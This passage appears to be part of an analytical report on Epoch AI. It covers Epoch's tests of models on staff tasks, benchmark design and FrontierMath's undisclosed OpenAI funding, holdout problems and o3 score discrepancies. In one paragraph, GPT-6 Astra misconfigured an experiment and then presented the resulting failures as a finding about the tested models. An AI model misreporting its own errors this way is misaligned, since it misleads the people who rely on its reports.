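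Epoch then tested AI on its own staff's work. Ho had first tried this in February 2026, in Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, and the AI systems failed every task he chose from his job. In October, Kelly Hong and Burnham published a larger test as the first of the Epoch Automation Reports. They gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

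Epoch graded the results by hand, using the standards it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over a task, and they judged that Epoch would have rejected or sent back for revision every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

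Some of the errors were serious. In a pilot experiment, Astra limited the tested models' responses to so short a length that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, though its own set-up had caused them. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Both models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

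A score of 65% can be much less useful than it sounds. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it will succeed about 60% of the time, and at 99%, about 90% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example supports Hong and colleagues' expectation that economic effects will grow as models cross the threshold on more tasks.

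The average doesn't measure how much of Epoch's work AI can do, however. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out tasks that models can already do makes the remaining set look less automatable. The one-attempt rule is also strict, since employees often revise their work after feedback. And the scores don't measure the time a flawed draft can save if someone can correct it quickly.

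The result was the same for newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met Epoch's employee standard. This supports Sevilla's doubt about inferring usefulness from scores, although results from 11 tasks at one research institute can't show how AI would do in other workplaces.

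### Harder tests and checks on old ones

A classic reasoning benchmark uses only text, has answers that are easy to grade, and contains tasks that take experts no more than several hours and that experts do better than AI. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham recommended giving up at least one of these features at a time for future benchmarks.

Adding images takes relatively little work. Epoch's staff photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part, and the best models got about 40% right. Longer tasks could include big software projects or a sequence of card games in which a player should learn from experience. But these changes may not keep benchmarks hard for long. SpireClimb requires long stretches of play, and the best models took only six months to go from struggling to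 beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty.

Benchmark makers can also set problems that no human has solved. Epoch does this in FrontierMath: Open Problems, where a computer program can check a proposed solution even though nobody knows one yet. Other benchmark makers ask models to make software run faster, so a model can score higher than the best human result.

Giving up easy grading addresses Sevilla's concern most directly, because useful work rarely has a short correct answer. Burnham's example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions. He suggested submitting AI work to law reviews, short-story contests and conference paper awards, where people already have ways of judging quality. This would be slower and more expensive than an automatic test, and Burnham conceded on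 the podcast that Epoch couldn't run it on every interesting new model. It would be less suited, then, to the hub's original purpose of testing many models in the same way.

A harder benchmark still needs a reliable answer key. Besiroglu told Pillay in December 2024 that about 10% of FrontierMath's problems probably had incorrect solutions, a rate he considered comparable to other machine learning benchmarks. At that rate, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only about 90%, and a model could score higher only by matching some of the key's wrong answers.

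In October 2026, Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews to audit AI benchmarks and publish verdicts on their quality, as *The Epoch Brief* announced. Later that month, it graded one benchmark as Verified and three as Flawed. Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common serious flaws are, but even Epoch's specialist reviewers found too little information to reach a verdict on the other four.

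## How was the work received, and is Epoch independent enough to be trusted?

In June 2025, Sevilla wrote for Epoch AI that the institute was pleased with the "positive reception" of its benchmark dashboard, but he gave no examples. Better evidence came in 2026, when other people started using the Epoch Capabilities Index in their own work.

Early publicity mostly concerned other Epoch projects. In its 2024 impact report, Epoch AI listed coverage of FrontierMath in Science, Ars Technica and TIME. It also wrote that the heads of Microsoft and Google and the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, had cited its data. That data included the hub's test results, but the hub had been open for only about a month, so most citations were probably to older figures on computation and hardware.

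Researchers now use the index when they need a single number for a model's capability. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared models' index scores, which ran from 114 to 155, with the accuracy of their forecasts, and found that more capable models sometimes forecast worse. This comparison alone doesn't show that capability was the cause, because models with higher scores also tend to be newer and trained differently. The paper therefore repeated the comparison among OpenAI's models alone and included a separate experiment on two sizes of Llama 3.1.

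*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, tested several of its hypotheses using a frozen copy of the ECI scores from April 2026. When its researchers repeated part of the analysis with a rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, two of the results kept the same direction. The paper notes that the ECI takes a model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort, so someone using a cheaper setting may get worse performance than the index suggests. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) also used the index's data, which Epoch's open licence allows.

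Anthropic, whose models Epoch tests, has made the most consequential use of Epoch's work so far. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method to check whether its own progress was speeding up. It combined scores for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The recent rate of improvement was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where Anthropic put the break between the two periods.

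Anthropic wanted to know whether AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress. It concluded that AI had not, mainly because human researchers had made the advances behind the speed-up, but said it could not publish the details. Outsiders can recalculate Epoch's index from public scores, but not Anthropic's version.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score of 25.2% on the benchmark, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

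In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. More than 60 had contributed, and according to the post, most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Someone willing to help an independent institute measure AI might refuse to help a company develop it.

Tamay Besiroglu apologised on Epoch's behalf. He said the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier and Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to disclose it. Epoch then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problem statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it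 needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch didn't name OpenAI in November because of the contract. It had asked for permission before the launch but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch acknowledged, though, that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so the contract doesn't explain why so many of them knew nothing.

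Critics also objected to OpenAI's privileged access. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, reported for Fortune that the AI researcher Gary Marcus had called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked whether OpenAI had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Besiroglu answered that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use them in training.

A verbal promise is hard to enforce, and Epoch couldn't inspect OpenAI's training data to check it. A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't stop a company from using them to choose which experimental models to develop further, which would tend to raise its score as well. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, denied this too, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

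Epoch's main safeguard was the holdout set, but it wasn't ready. Besiroglu had written as though it already existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said his team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had tested o3 on the holdout problems.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, attributed the clarification to Sevilla and Besiroglu, Epoch's director and associate director. He argued that the planned holdout set would not really be a holdout, because OpenAI would have the problem statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them, while its competitors would see nothing in advance.

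Romer is right that withholding only the solutions gives weaker protection, but it still gives some. Solutions that a company already holds could end up in its training data by accident, whereas having people solve 50 FrontierMath problems in order to cheat would be deliberate fraud, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

### Epoch's own test of o3

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. Epoch tested o3 after its public release in April 2025, and Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that it scored about 10%. But this wasn't the test Glazer had described. The model had changed since December, and even with a 50-problem holdout in place, OpenAI would have had the solutions to at least 240 of the 290 problems Epoch used.

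Chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 25% to 10%, which is about four standard errors if we treat both sets of problems as random samples. The change of problems probably doesn't fully explain the fall either. OpenAI had tested the December model on an older set of 180 problems, and it solved about 45. If Epoch's newer set kept all of these except ten that Epoch had made public, and those ten were of typical difficulty, the December model would have scored about 15% on the newer set even if it had failed every problem Epoch added.

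Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests two other causes. OpenAI may have used better software around the model, or let it do more computation while answering. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) supports the second explanation. OpenAI told ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs its own reasoning benchmark, that the public o3 was a different model from the December preview and had less computation available.

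ARC Prize had tested both versions on its benchmark, which OpenAI didn't own. The preview scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with more, while the public o3 scored 53% at its medium setting. On the logistic curve behind Epoch's index, assuming a slope of 1 for both benchmarks, the fall from 76% to 53% is 1.0 unit, similar to the fall of 1.1 on FrontierMath. However, OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC Prize's dataset and had not directly trained the public model on it, which could account for some of the drop on ARC Prize's benchmark.

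Epoch's result shows that people using the public o3 couldn't expect the performance OpenAI had advertised. It doesn't show that the December score was false. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promise, because a model could score 10% with or without having trained on some of the problems.

A more direct check is to compare a model's results on problems that OpenAI has with its results on problems that it doesn't. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports both for a later model, GPT-5 Pro, on the benchmark's hardest tier. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems Epoch used. Epoch held back the other 20 along with their solutions, which is the stronger kind of holdout that Romer wanted. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 and five of the 20. If it had learned the answers in training, we would expect it to do better on the 28. But the numbers are small. If the two groups were equally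 hard, at least five of the eight solved problems would fall in the held-out group by chance about 18% of the time.

The 25% score also misled people in a way unrelated to OpenAI's access. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an employee of the European AI Office, writing in a personal capacity, recalled being alarmed by the score. Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The employee changed their mind once people could use o3-mini, a smaller model that scored 20%, and decided that both they and Glazer had read too much into o3's result.

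### What Sevilla conceded and promised

In his June 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Sevilla accepted much of the criticism. He wrote that OpenAI being the only AI company with access to FrontierMath had "diminished confidence" in its models' results. He also called it a mistake to have told contributors about the funding only if they explicitly asked.

He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access to them, either by publishing a benchmark or by offering any company structured access for a fee. Epoch would also tell every contributor who was paying, and it would not release a benchmark without naming its funders.

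Epoch has been much more open about FrontierMath's funding since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as of November 2026, discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. But the unequal access that Sevilla blamed for the loss of confidence remains. He had promised equal access only for future benchmarks, and OpenAI had already commissioned FrontierMath's hardest tier when he made that promise.

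### Who pays Epoch?

Epoch still works for AI companies, and Sevilla didn't promise that it would stop. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists model evaluations for xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. In 2026, Google DeepMind also paid Epoch to test DeepMind's AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI, one of DeepMind's main competitors, had commissioned and could partly see. OpenAI paid that year for an audit of FrontierMath's data and a program for checking answers to its open problems. Anthropic paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024.

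Epoch handled this conflict well in its work for xAI. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any result. It then published an unflattering score of 2% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. The score is uncertain because technical failures, which Epoch explained, affected eight of the 48 problems. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored about 19%.

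Testing models before release is harder to reconcile with openness, because it may come with the confidentiality agreements that had worried Sevilla. Epoch had done such testing on Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026. In the system card's section on external testing, Anthropic wrote only that it had incorporated the findings of Epoch and METR into its own risk assessment, without saying what Epoch had found.

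Most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations, not from AI companies. In October 2026, it received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. This brought Coefficient's listed grants since 2022 to $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Coefficient has no AI model to promote, so its funding creates a less direct conflict of interest than a lab's would. But Epoch depends so heavily on this one donor that it may find it hard to pursue questions the donor considers unimportant.

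Epoch lists its corporate clients but not what they pay, so outsiders can't tell how much money it would lose by offending one. It says that when choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It also holds AI and semiconductor stocks in a diversified portfolio, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry it measures.

### Does the dispute affect the hub?

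The dispute was about who owned and could see one benchmark, FrontierMath, not about how the hub runs its tests. OpenAI had no special access to the hub's first two benchmarks, and Epoch publishes logs for many of its runs. FrontierMath is also one of dozens of benchmarks in the index, which limits how much an unfair advantage on it could raise a company's overall score.

But the hub also publishes FrontierMath scores, and outsiders can't check most of the problems behind them. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two faulty problems in the hardest tier, each worth about two percentage points. Every model it named as having solved either problem was from OpenAI. Epoch disclosed this, and for the problem whose wording was wrong, it retested every model that had scored above 10%. That is reasonable evidence of fair treatment, but readers still have to trust that Epoch's corrected answers are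 right.

Epoch's own checks had missed many more errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. That June, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of them, fixing 135 problems and removing 12.

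Both of o3's scores came from the uncorrected benchmark, so neither is a precise measure of its mathematical ability. The errors also provide another way to check for contamination. A model that reproduced many of the old key's wrong answers, especially ones a mathematician would be unlikely to reach by mistake, might have seen the key.

Nothing in this record suggests that Epoch altered a result to please a funder. Epoch is independent enough to be trusted to compare models on public benchmarks, where readers can check much of its work. A small lead for an OpenAI model on FrontierMath deserves more caution, at least until Epoch shows that it also holds on problems OpenAI has never had access to.
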